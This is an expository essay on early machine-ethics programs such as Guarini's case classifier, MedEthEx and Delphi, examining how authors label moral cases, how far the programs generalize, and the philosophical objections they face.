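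The order in which an author labels her cases may affect her verdicts. If she considers the pregnancy case before the violinist case, she may be more or less inclined to treat them alike than if she starts with the violinist. She could check this by shuffling the cases and labelling them again a few months later, and any verdict that changed would be a poor candidate for ground truth.

These experiments do not show that every expert verdict is unreliable. The order of the cases changed people's judgments of the switch case more than those of the footbridge case, and it would probably have very little effect on their view of killing for money. The scenarios were also famous puzzles, chosen because they provoke conflicting intuitions. An ethicist who has spent years discussing patients who refuse treatment may have learned things about those patients that a trolley problem cannot test.

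Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention evidence that philosophers reason unusually well in other ways. In one study, philosophers did better on mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and in another, philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than the comparison groups. An ethicist might therefore be more useful for finding the relevant features of a case and defending a verdict than for settling which verdict is correct.

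Experts can disagree even when their individual judgments are stable. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63% favoured switching the trolley and 13% opposed it. In the footbridge case, about 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% opposed it. The rest gave other answers.

Going by these figures, a case's label can depend heavily on which philosopher assigns it. Of those who took a side on the footbridge case, about 72% (56 out of 78) opposed pushing. If two of them were picked at random to label the case, they would disagree about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). For the switch case, they would disagree about 28% of the time.

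The survey also complicates the MedEthEx team's reason for rejecting Bentham's utilitarianism, that it can permit killing one person to save five. Most philosophers who took a side rejected this in the footbridge case, but most accepted it in the switch case. A case set with only one of these cases would misrepresent their views.

### Verdicts the author may later change

Another defence treats an author's verdict as a starting point that the author can later revise. Rawls's 1951 procedure, which Delphi's developers invoked, starts from the *considered judgments* of competent people. A considered judgment must follow a careful inquiry into the facts, and the judge must feel certain of it and have nothing to gain from the outcome. Other competent judges must also have reached the same verdict on similar cases. A principle that explains most of these judgments may, on reflection, seem more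 reliable than a judgment that conflicts with it, and the judge should then give up that judgment.

One author can meet several of these conditions alone, but not the requirement that other judges agree. The defence also needs a procedure for changing verdicts. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarizes research, an article on machine ethics recommends a framework that allows for updates because ethical theory has not resolved every dilemma. GenEth provided part of such a procedure by detecting contradictions between its training cases. Guarini suggests that a more elaborate system could reflect explicitly on the standards implicit in its network and then change how the network classifies cases, but he did not build one.

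During testing, researchers usually treat a mismatch as the program's mistake. If the verdicts are provisional, some mismatches should lead the author to reconsider the verdict. But revising verdicts after seeing the program's answers can inflate its score. Suppose a program matches its author on 40 of 50 cases, and the author reconsiders the other ten and decides the program was right about four. The score rises from 80% to 88%, although the program has not changed.

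The four revisions may all be sensible, but the author looked only for mistakes whose correction would favour the program. The 40 matches may include cases that the author and the program both got wrong. It would be fairer for the author to reconsider all 50 cases without seeing the program's answers, and then report the score before and after.

### A moral outlook that someone might hold

Guarini's defence, which requires neither expertise nor agreement, is that he is studying the nature of moral reasons and takes no side on first-order questions such as whether abortion is wrong. When he discusses whether planning makes a killing worse, he says that "intuitions do vary" and that he doesn't expect everyone to agree with his example. He considers his general approach compatible with both relativist and non-relativist views of ethics.

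This is the best defence of his labels, because an experiment on learning does not need true verdicts. He could test this by reversing the disputed labels and training a second network. If it learned the new verdicts just as well, his conclusions about learning would not depend on a view about abortion. If it learned them less well, the original verdicts might follow a simpler pattern in this set of features.

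A particularist might object that the original question was how someone could learn the difference between right and wrong. Dancy believes that moral questions have right answers, so he would not count every consistent set of labels as moral knowledge. A network trained on a cruel person's verdicts could learn them very accurately and still learn only what that person calls right and wrong.

Guarini can answer that a child of cruel parents and a child of kind ones may learn morality from examples in much the same way. A network could help to explain that process whichever parents supplied its examples, but it cannot explain how either child could find out that the parents were mistaken.

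He is neutral about the verdicts but not about his choice of features. The designer of a practical machine, such as one of the "nannybots" that *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* mentions, could not use the same defence, because a parent who objected to a nannybot's behaviour would not be reassured to hear that it represented a possible moral outlook.

### Bad data and bad training

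In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) gives two requirements for trusting a moral intuition that came from experience. The learner needs good data, meaning a sufficiently representative set of cases, and a good trainer, meaning feedback that fits the values of the people who will evaluate the result.

He illustrates both with fishing. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but be unprepared for ice fishing in Manitoba, because the training cases were too different. Even a learner who has seen every kind of fish needs an instructor who knows which ones are worth catching, and that depends on whether the aim is fish that are tasty, easy to sell, sustainable or challenging to catch.

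Guarini's cases of killing and allowing to die would be bad data for a program that had to judge white lies, even if every verdict were right, because they don't cover lying. MedEthEx had much less of this problem within its own dilemma, because the team could list all 18 possible combinations of scores. If it gives bad advice on that dilemma, the likely causes are the verdicts and the scoring.

A case set's author has also learned from cases, and Greene thinks imaginary dilemmas expose the limits of that learning. In ordinary life, pushing someone off a bridge causes a death and saves nobody, so a strong aversion to it is worth learning. The footbridge case stipulates that the push will save five people. The aversion remains, although it developed in response to a different kind of situation. If an author relies on it when labelling the case, the author's lack of relevant experience makes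 the label bad training data for the machine.

Greene expects bad training to matter more in public controversies. A community may give its members plenty of relevant experience but reward them for agreeing with its side. Verdicts from 1,000 of its members would then be no better than verdicts from ten.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whose more optimistic view Greene discusses. Railton imagines a defence lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. Although she can't fully explain the feeling, she abandons her usual detached manner, speaks from conviction and wins. Similarly, an ethicist might sense that a patient's refusal comes from despair before being able to say what suggested it.

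Railton also defends people's reactions to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, take precautions and suffer no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to explain why. Railton argues that the two took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though the story ends well. On this view, an author's verdict can reflect something that the list of features omits.

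Greene accepts that learned intuitions can be sophisticated, and treats his disagreement with Railton as one of emphasis. But Railton's lawyer learns from the jury's verdict whether her change of style worked, just as a chess player learns from winning or losing. Someone who decides that Jill may kill Jack to escape a burden gets no such feedback. An ethicist who advises on real patients gets some feedback, since a patient may later be grateful or angry, but neither reaction proves the advice was right.

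Greene defines a good trainer by the values the evaluators hold, whoever they are. Training that meets this definition would make a program agree with the evaluators, but the program would be morally right only if their values were right.

### From what people judge to what they ought to do

Hooker and Kim, who had already objected to MedEthEx's treatment of autonomy, took up this problem with the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson in *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021). They argue that observations of what people value cannot by themselves justify a norm. They rely on the *is-ought gap*, the claim that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do.

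"Most ethicists would accept this patient's refusal" is a claim about ethicists, and it does not imply that a health worker ought to accept the refusal. That conclusion would follow if we added the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agree, but they ask what justifies that premise.

They consider using professional philosophers' opinions as training data, citing the Andersons, but point to research on bias in philosophers' judgments. A developer would need independent principles to decide which opinions are good enough to train on, because learning those principles from the same opinions would be circular.

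Their own proposal gives machine learning a smaller job. Designers begin with principles from ethical theory, written in formal logic. For each action a machine might take, the principles generate a *test proposition*, and the action is ethical only if that proposition is true. Machine learning then helps determine whether the proposition is true. For Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's seller, a test proposition might say that customers would still believe sellers even if every seller with the same motive concealed the details of an item. This is a factual claim, so a program could look for evidence about it without deciding whether concealment is wrong.

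The is-ought argument works against treating a survey of opinions as a moral proof, but it has less force against an ethicist who labels cases. When Susan Anderson decides that a health worker should accept a refusal, she makes a moral claim rather than reporting an observation about herself. An argument that uses her claim as a premise already contains an "ought", so it doesn't have to derive one from facts alone. Her claim may still be unjustified, but a critic would have to show what is wrong with her reasons.

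Kim and colleagues face that problem with their principles as well. They briefly explain why they find the principles reasonable, but refer readers to the philosophical literature instead of defending them in the paper. Choosing principles also does not avoid the biases they cite. In their 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read the scenarios also influenced which general principles they later endorsed, including the principle of double effect.

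A questionnaire answer is a much weaker basis for a principle than a worked-out theory, so this does not refute Kim and colleagues. But philosophers also test theories against cases, and many would reject a principle that permitted killing Jack for money.

Kim and colleagues accept that a norm learned from examples can be legitimate if ethical principles validate it. An author seeking that validation could publish a reason with each verdict, as the engineering board does with its opinions. Other people could then test the reason against a principle or another case, which they cannot do with only a label of −1.

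## What success on a few dozen cases shows about new ones

A program that reproduced an author's verdicts on one set of test cases could fail on the next set, even if everyone accepted those verdicts. How well its success predicts its performance on a new case depends on how that case differs from the old ones.

Some cases only recombine features a program has already learned. If Guarini's network has learned about killing, revenge and saving innocent lives from separate cases, "Jack kills Jill out of revenge, and the lives of many innocents are saved" is a *new combination* of those features. Other cases contain a *new feature*. If Jill kills Jack after promising to protect him, the network has no phrase for the promise, but anyone who noticed the gap could add one.

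The hardest cases involve a feature that nobody has thought to list. Suppose a committee in the 1950s had listed everything that could matter when a patient agrees to a blood test. It would probably have left out the patient's sisters, who seemed to have no stake in the result. A genetic test can now reveal that the sisters may be at risk of the same disease, and they may not want to know. Somebody had to notice this problem before anyone could add it to a list.

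Nearly all the tests of the early systems used new combinations:

| System | How the test cases were new |
|---|---|
| Guarini's classifier | Other combinations of the same 18 phrases |
| Truth-Teller | New pairings of stories that people had already encoded |
| SIROCCO | Other board cases, which people first translated into a fixed vocabulary |
| MedEthEx | The 14 combinations of scores left over from training |
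| GenEth | Eleven new questions, answered from features an ethicist had already entered |
| Casuist BDI-Agent | No test |
| MoralDM | Scenarios on other subjects, some with values missing from the program's list |
| Delphi | Held-back sentences from the same sources, and 259 cases with altered circumstances |

MoralDM generalized a little further than the others because it could answer a question about settlements by comparing it with other scenarios, without a rule that land could be sacred. Delphi accepted any sentence, so users could introduce new features, but rewording a question sometimes changed the verdict.

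SIROCCO's cases came from outside the project, so they could contain facts that its designers had not expected. But an encoder first had to express those facts in the program's language or leave them out, so a good result depended partly on how well the encoder handled them.

### Counting the cases Guarini could have written

The phrases in Guarini's vocabulary allow many more cases than he used. Suppose that each case has at most one motive and one consequence. There are two choices for who acts, two actions, seven options for the motive (six motives or none) and nine for the consequence (eight or none):

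2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252

These 252 descriptions cover 126 different situations, because half of them are the other half with Jack and Jill swapped. Guarini used 326 cases, so if none is a duplicate, at least 74 must have more than one motive or consequence.

If a case can have any number of motives and consequences, each of those 14 phrases is either present or absent, and the total rises to 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 possible cases. Guarini's cases are about 0.5% of these. Many of the others would hardly make sense, such as a killing with all six motives and all eight consequences, so the percentage understates how well he covered the situations worth asking about.

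The easiest new case is a training case with the names swapped. Each training case has only one such mirror image, so at most 59 of the 267 test cases can be of this kind. If the test set repeats no training case, at least 208 test cases differ from every training case in more than who does what to whom. Those cases are a much harder test of recombination than the mirror-image examples from the first network.

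Every case follows the same pattern, in which one agent does one thing to another. "Jill kills Jack because Jack was about to kill two children" gives one killing as the reason for another, and the pattern has no place for the killing Jack was about to commit except in a stock phrase such as "to defend the innocent". A new case can therefore be described in familiar words even though the network cannot take it as input. Guarini says that the classifier does not handle relations between relations, though he thinks it far from obvious that a simple recurrent network could not learn to.

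His best reported result is 66 correct verdicts out of 66 on the cases about freedom from an imposed burden. A program that failed on 4.5% of a large pool would still get 66 randomly chosen cases all right about 5% of the time. If most of the 66 come in mirror-image pairs, they are closer to 33 separate tests, and a program with an error rate of about 9% would have a similar chance of a perfect score.

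These calculations also assume random selection, but Guarini wrote the cases himself. His result is good evidence about other cases he might have written with the same phrases. A nurse or judge describing a real death would choose different facts.

### Ten weights that reproduce the sample verdicts

A network that succeeds on new combinations may have learned very little about how features interact. Suppose each phrase has a fixed weight, and an act counts as permissible if the weights in its case add up to more than zero. The weights below are invented, and the names "Jack" and "Jill" each have a weight of zero.

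| Phrase | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kills | −6 |
| Allows to die | −1 |
| To make money | −2 |
| Out of revenge | −2 |
| In self-defence | +7 |
| To defend the innocent | +3 |
| The lives of many innocents are saved | +7 |
| Freedom from an imposed burden (as motive or result) | +2 |
| Freedom from nine months in bed | +1 |
| Freedom from invasion of privacy | +1 |

These weights give the intended verdict on all three sample cases that Guarini lists, and on the violinist and pregnancy cases that he describes:

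| Case | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −6 − 2 = −8 | Impermissible |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 − 2 = −3 | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and the lives of many innocents are saved | −6 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 11 | Permissible |
| Jill allows Jack to die, and freedom from an imposed burden results | −1 + 2 = 1 | Permissible |
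| Jill kills Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results | −6 + 2 = −4 | Impermissible |
| Case C, the very difficult pregnancy | −6 + 2 + 1 + 1 = −2 | Impermissible |

They also agree with the network's verdicts on killing with no motive or consequence (−6, impermissible) and on freedom from a burden with the action left blank (+2, permissible).

Some set of ten weights would probably fit so few verdicts, so the example does not show that fixed weights would work for all 326 cases. Anyone with the full set could test this by choosing weights from the 59 training cases and using them to score the 267 test cases. If the weighted totals were as accurate as the network, the network's success on new combinations would show only that it had recovered the weighting Guarini used when he labelled the cases.

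That would still be generalization, and it would support the first half of the hypothesis he took from Dancy. But it would count against the second half, that a network could generalize without standards of any kind, because a fixed weight for killing is a strong contributory standard.

Some sets of verdicts cannot come from fixed weights. Suppose that someone persuaded by Rachels thinks it is right to kill a dying patient quickly and wrong to let the patient die slowly, but agrees with Guarini's labels for the burden cases:

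- Jill kills Jack, and extreme suffering is relieved: permissible.
- Jill allows Jack to die, and extreme suffering is relieved: impermissible.
- Jill kills Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results: impermissible.
- Jill allows Jack to die, and freedom from an imposed burden results: permissible.

The first two verdicts require killing to have a higher weight than allowing to die, since nothing else differs between the two cases, but the last two require it to have a lower weight. No weights can meet both requirements, and moving the cut-off point away from zero does not help.

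Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this pattern famous in 1969, when they analysed what networks without hidden units cannot learn. Guarini's network has hidden units, so it could in principle learn all four verdicts. If it did, and then classified new cases of the same kind correctly, it would show a sensitivity to context that no list of fixed weights could match. But Guarini reports that killing reliably moves a case towards the impermissible side, which suggests that the classifier did not learn any such reversal.

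### 792 weights and 59 cases

A critic might also point out how many adjustable numbers, or weights, the network has. If all 24 context units connect to all 24 hidden units, there are 576 weights between them, plus 192 from the input units and 24 to the output. The total is 792, or about 13 for each of the 59 training cases.

A network with 792 weights could memorize 59 verdicts and learn nothing that applied to a new case, just as a curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every point on a graph and still swing wildly between them. The ratio of weights to verdicts is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is not enough to show that this happened.

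One reason is that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Renumbering the hidden units and moving their connections with them doesn't change the network's verdicts, and 24 units can be ordered in about 6 × 10²³ ways. The network therefore has far fewer distinct behaviours than possible sets of weights. The size of the weights matters too. Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that a network with many weights can still generalize well if they are small.

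Subcase training also gave the network more than 59 targets. Many of them overlap, but they still restrict what the weights can be.

Delphi had 11 billion weights and about 1.7 million training entries, or more than 6,000 weights per entry, yet it judged most held-back examples correctly. Delphi had earlier been trained on ordinary text, so it is only loosely comparable to Guarini's network, but its results show that a ratio of 13 weights per training case doesn't guarantee failure on new cases.

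Test cases directly address the worry that a network has only memorized its training verdicts, because such a network would do no better on them than guessing. A low ratio of weights to training cases would not be enough to show success. For example, a rule with a single weight, attached to the name "Jack", could memorize very little and would still be useless.

A useful experiment would be to train 20 networks on the same 59 cases, each from different random starting weights, and compare their verdicts on the 126 situations with at most one motive and one consequence. Where the networks disagreed, the training cases would not have determined the answer. The author could then label a few of those situations and add them to the set.

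### Seeing what rape and slavery have in common

None of this helps with a feature that the program cannot register. If someone assigned eight numbers to "Jill had promised to protect Jack" and gave them to the classifier, it would still produce a verdict. The verdict would depend on how those numbers happened to resemble the ones for familiar phrases, and the output would not show that the phrase was new.

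Guarini considers this problem using two of the cases he wrote, one about rape and one about enslavement, whose descriptions share no feature. Someone who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly find the two cases much more alike, because both acts violate the victim's autonomy.

He looks for ways to give a network this ability. In the first, a separate system reads the description, infers that the case involves autonomy, and passes a fuller description to the classifier. This works only for features that were in the classifier's training, so if autonomy was not among them, the classifier cannot use the added information.

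Another possibility is to rewrite all the relevant training cases to mention autonomy and then retrain the network. Guarini doubts that people learn this way, because retraining takes time, while a new concept can almost immediately change how someone sees a case.

His last suggestion is to give the trained network only a handful of extra cases that mention autonomy. He says this might work quickly, but adds that the "might" looms "very, very large indeed". He does not mention that training a network on new material can destroy much of what it learned before, as the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found in 1989. A classifier trained on five new cases about autonomy might start to get self-defence cases wrong.

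Guarini calls these suggestions sketchy and too simple. They rely on written descriptions of cases, while people often see or hear what is happening. They also place the inference about autonomy before the verdict, but someone who already thinks an act is wrong may be more likely to notice that it violates autonomy. If so, the two systems would have to influence each other.

All his suggestions require either that the separate system already have the concept of autonomy or that a researcher write it into the cases. They are ways of adding a new feature once somebody knows what it is. GenEth has a similar limit, because the ethicist has to think of the feature that separates two clashing cases. The program prompts the ethicist for a missing feature only if leaving it out causes a clash.

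An author could look for omissions by asking outsiders to judge each case twice, first from a full account and then from the program's description. Suppose 12 nurses read about a patient who refuses an operation because nobody else can care for her disabled son. If they judge the case differently when they see only scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, the scores have left out something important. This method could reveal features that people respond to but haven't listed. It would have missed the sisters' interest in a genetic test if the nurses had not thought of it either.

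### Objections to these systems and to machine ethics in general

Wallach, who knew the case-based systems well, warned that the first network was sensitive to its training cases. He and the philosopher Colin Allen later wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), a book on the wider range of approaches.

Guarini makes the other criticism in a note to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. He says that the Andersons' learning program produced a principle short enough for people to reason with, but that its domain was "very limited". The Andersons could reply that a narrow domain let them cover every possible combination of scores, which Guarini could not do with 65,536 descriptions. But the combinations are complete only as long as three duties are enough to describe the patient's situation.

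Other critics discuss machine ethics more broadly. Their arguments may still apply to programs like these, but somebody has to show how.

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, start from the frame problem, a difficulty for any system that reasons by applying rules to stored descriptions. The problem originally concerned what stays the same after an action. If a nurse moves a bottle of medicine, a robot should not have to check separately that the patient's age and the colour of the walls are unchanged. The broader version concerns relevance. The robot has thousands of facts stored and must find the few that matter now without examining them all.

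In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager considers the technical frame problem solved and the problem of detecting relevance still open. He develops the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotions solve the relevance problem in people by quickly drawing attention to what matters. For example, a nurse might feel uneasy about a refusal before she knows why, and start asking about the patient's family. Guarini also allows that emotion may help shape how people group moral cases, but his network has no emotional component.

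Horgan and Timmons argue that the difficulty favours the conclusions that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematize morality and that people can master morality without such a system. The first conclusion is a reason to doubt that adding more duties and cases to MedEthEx would eventually produce a rule that covers all of morality, though it does not refute the existing rule, which only has to cover 18 combinations. It is not a problem for Guarini, who already rejects the idea that judging by analogy requires an exceptionless rule.

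Neither conclusion shows that a neural network has solved the problem of relevance, because Guarini supplied the relevant facts and his network never had to find them. A particularist therefore cannot cite the network as a system that identifies what matters without using principles.

Guarini points out, in discussing how lawyers use precedents, that it may be impossible to say in advance which earlier cases will matter in a dispute, but it does not follow that all of them matter at once. This makes the task look more manageable, because two lawyers need only a few precedents to argue about. They still need some way of finding the right ones, and SIROCCO was an attempt to help with that.

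Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, concludes that such agents are unlikely to have full moral competence but may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where moral sensitivity matters less. This fits the evidence from the case-based systems quite well, since a program does best when people can agree beforehand on what information it needs. It is less clear that medicine is one of these areas. MedEthEx uses the answers to only a few questions, but a health worker needs some sensitivity to answer them, for example to recognize that a patient's calm acceptance is really depression.

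Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. MedEthEx is a small-scale example. Its designers could check the rule's verdict on every combination of scores, but they could not guarantee that a health worker would give the right scores for a particular patient. Brundage adds that even a technical solution to machine ethics would not ensure good results for society. This is a strong objection to relying on such programs for safety, but it doesn't apply to a network that Guarini built to study moral reasoning.

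Guarini uses a computational limit to argue that people cannot consciously make all their moral judgments cohere. A hundred cases allow about a million statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Using a full truth table to check whether just 100 of them are consistent would take about 10³⁰ steps, and the universe is only about 10¹⁷ seconds old.

The conclusion is plausible, but the calculation exaggerates the difficulty for a machine. A program could check these particular statements by looking for loops, such as one statement that A is more like B than like C and another that A is more like C than like B. An ordinary computer could do this for a million statements, though a consistent set could still be morally mistaken.

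Some researchers have used versions of the trolley problem to validate the decisions of self-driving cars. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that this misapplies philosophical thought experiments and misunderstands what moral dilemmas are for. A philosopher may invent a dilemma to find out which differences matter to people, so a test that marks one answer correct assumes what the dilemma was meant to help investigate.

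This objection largely doesn't apply to Guarini, who used the violinist case to study how a comparison can change someone's mind and took no side on abortion. MoralDM's developers also used dilemmas to study human judgment. The objection would be stronger against anyone who took the classifier's 66 correct answers as evidence that it could advise a pregnant woman.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the work they surveyed lacked formal evaluation. By that standard, Guarini's 267 test cases and the Andersons' use of outside ethicists were better than usual, though both tests stayed close to the features that the designers had chosen.

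### What a toy can test

Guarini calls his network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of how different considerations might combine in quick, unreflective judgments. It has 57 units, including its context units, and he says he is not suggesting that it is biologically plausible. He also warns that findings about the classifier may not hold for more complex systems.

He argues that a toy is still worth building because a description can be useful long before it is complete. Medical researchers, for example, learned that patients may improve because they expect to, and that doctors may see the results they hope for, so they began running trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the real treatment. Researchers have almost certainly not found every source of bias, but nobody suggests that they should stop running trials until they have.

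The comparison with medical research supports building simple models, but it can't show that a particular model is good. Medical researchers learned about bias by studying patients and doctors, whereas Guarini trained his network on cases he wrote. The network therefore can't provide the same kind of evidence about human judgment. Researchers can use it to see what follows from a set of assumptions about learning, which is useful when people disagree about what is possible.

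Claims that something is impossible are especially easy to refute with a small example. A network that learns from 59 cases and correctly judges new combinations refutes the claim that no system could generalize from old cases to new ones unless its designers first wrote moral principles into it. The network doesn't have to work like a brain to refute this. Case C is evidence that a system can represent two cases as alike and still give them opposite verdicts, as long as distance between hidden values is a reasonable measure of likeness.

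One good example can show that something is possible, but it has to be an example of that thing. If Dancy is suggesting that learning can happen without contributory standards, a network that follows such standards doesn't support his suggestion, however high its score. The four verdicts about suffering and burdens would be a better place to start, because a system that learned them could not be adding up fixed weights. It might still follow a more complicated principle, so researchers would have to examine how it reaches its verdicts.

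A network's failure to learn is harder to interpret than its success. Some of Guarini's networks learned only with subcase training, and if he had tried only straight training, he might have blamed their design. Such a failure shows much less than the proof about the four verdicts, which covers every possible choice of weights and so establishes that no fixed weights can work.

This affects one of his more ambitious hopes for simple models. He suggests that if a model built on our best ideas about good reasoning does not work, or cannot handle larger problems, those ideas may not be good enough. That is possible, but a researcher should first try training the model another way.
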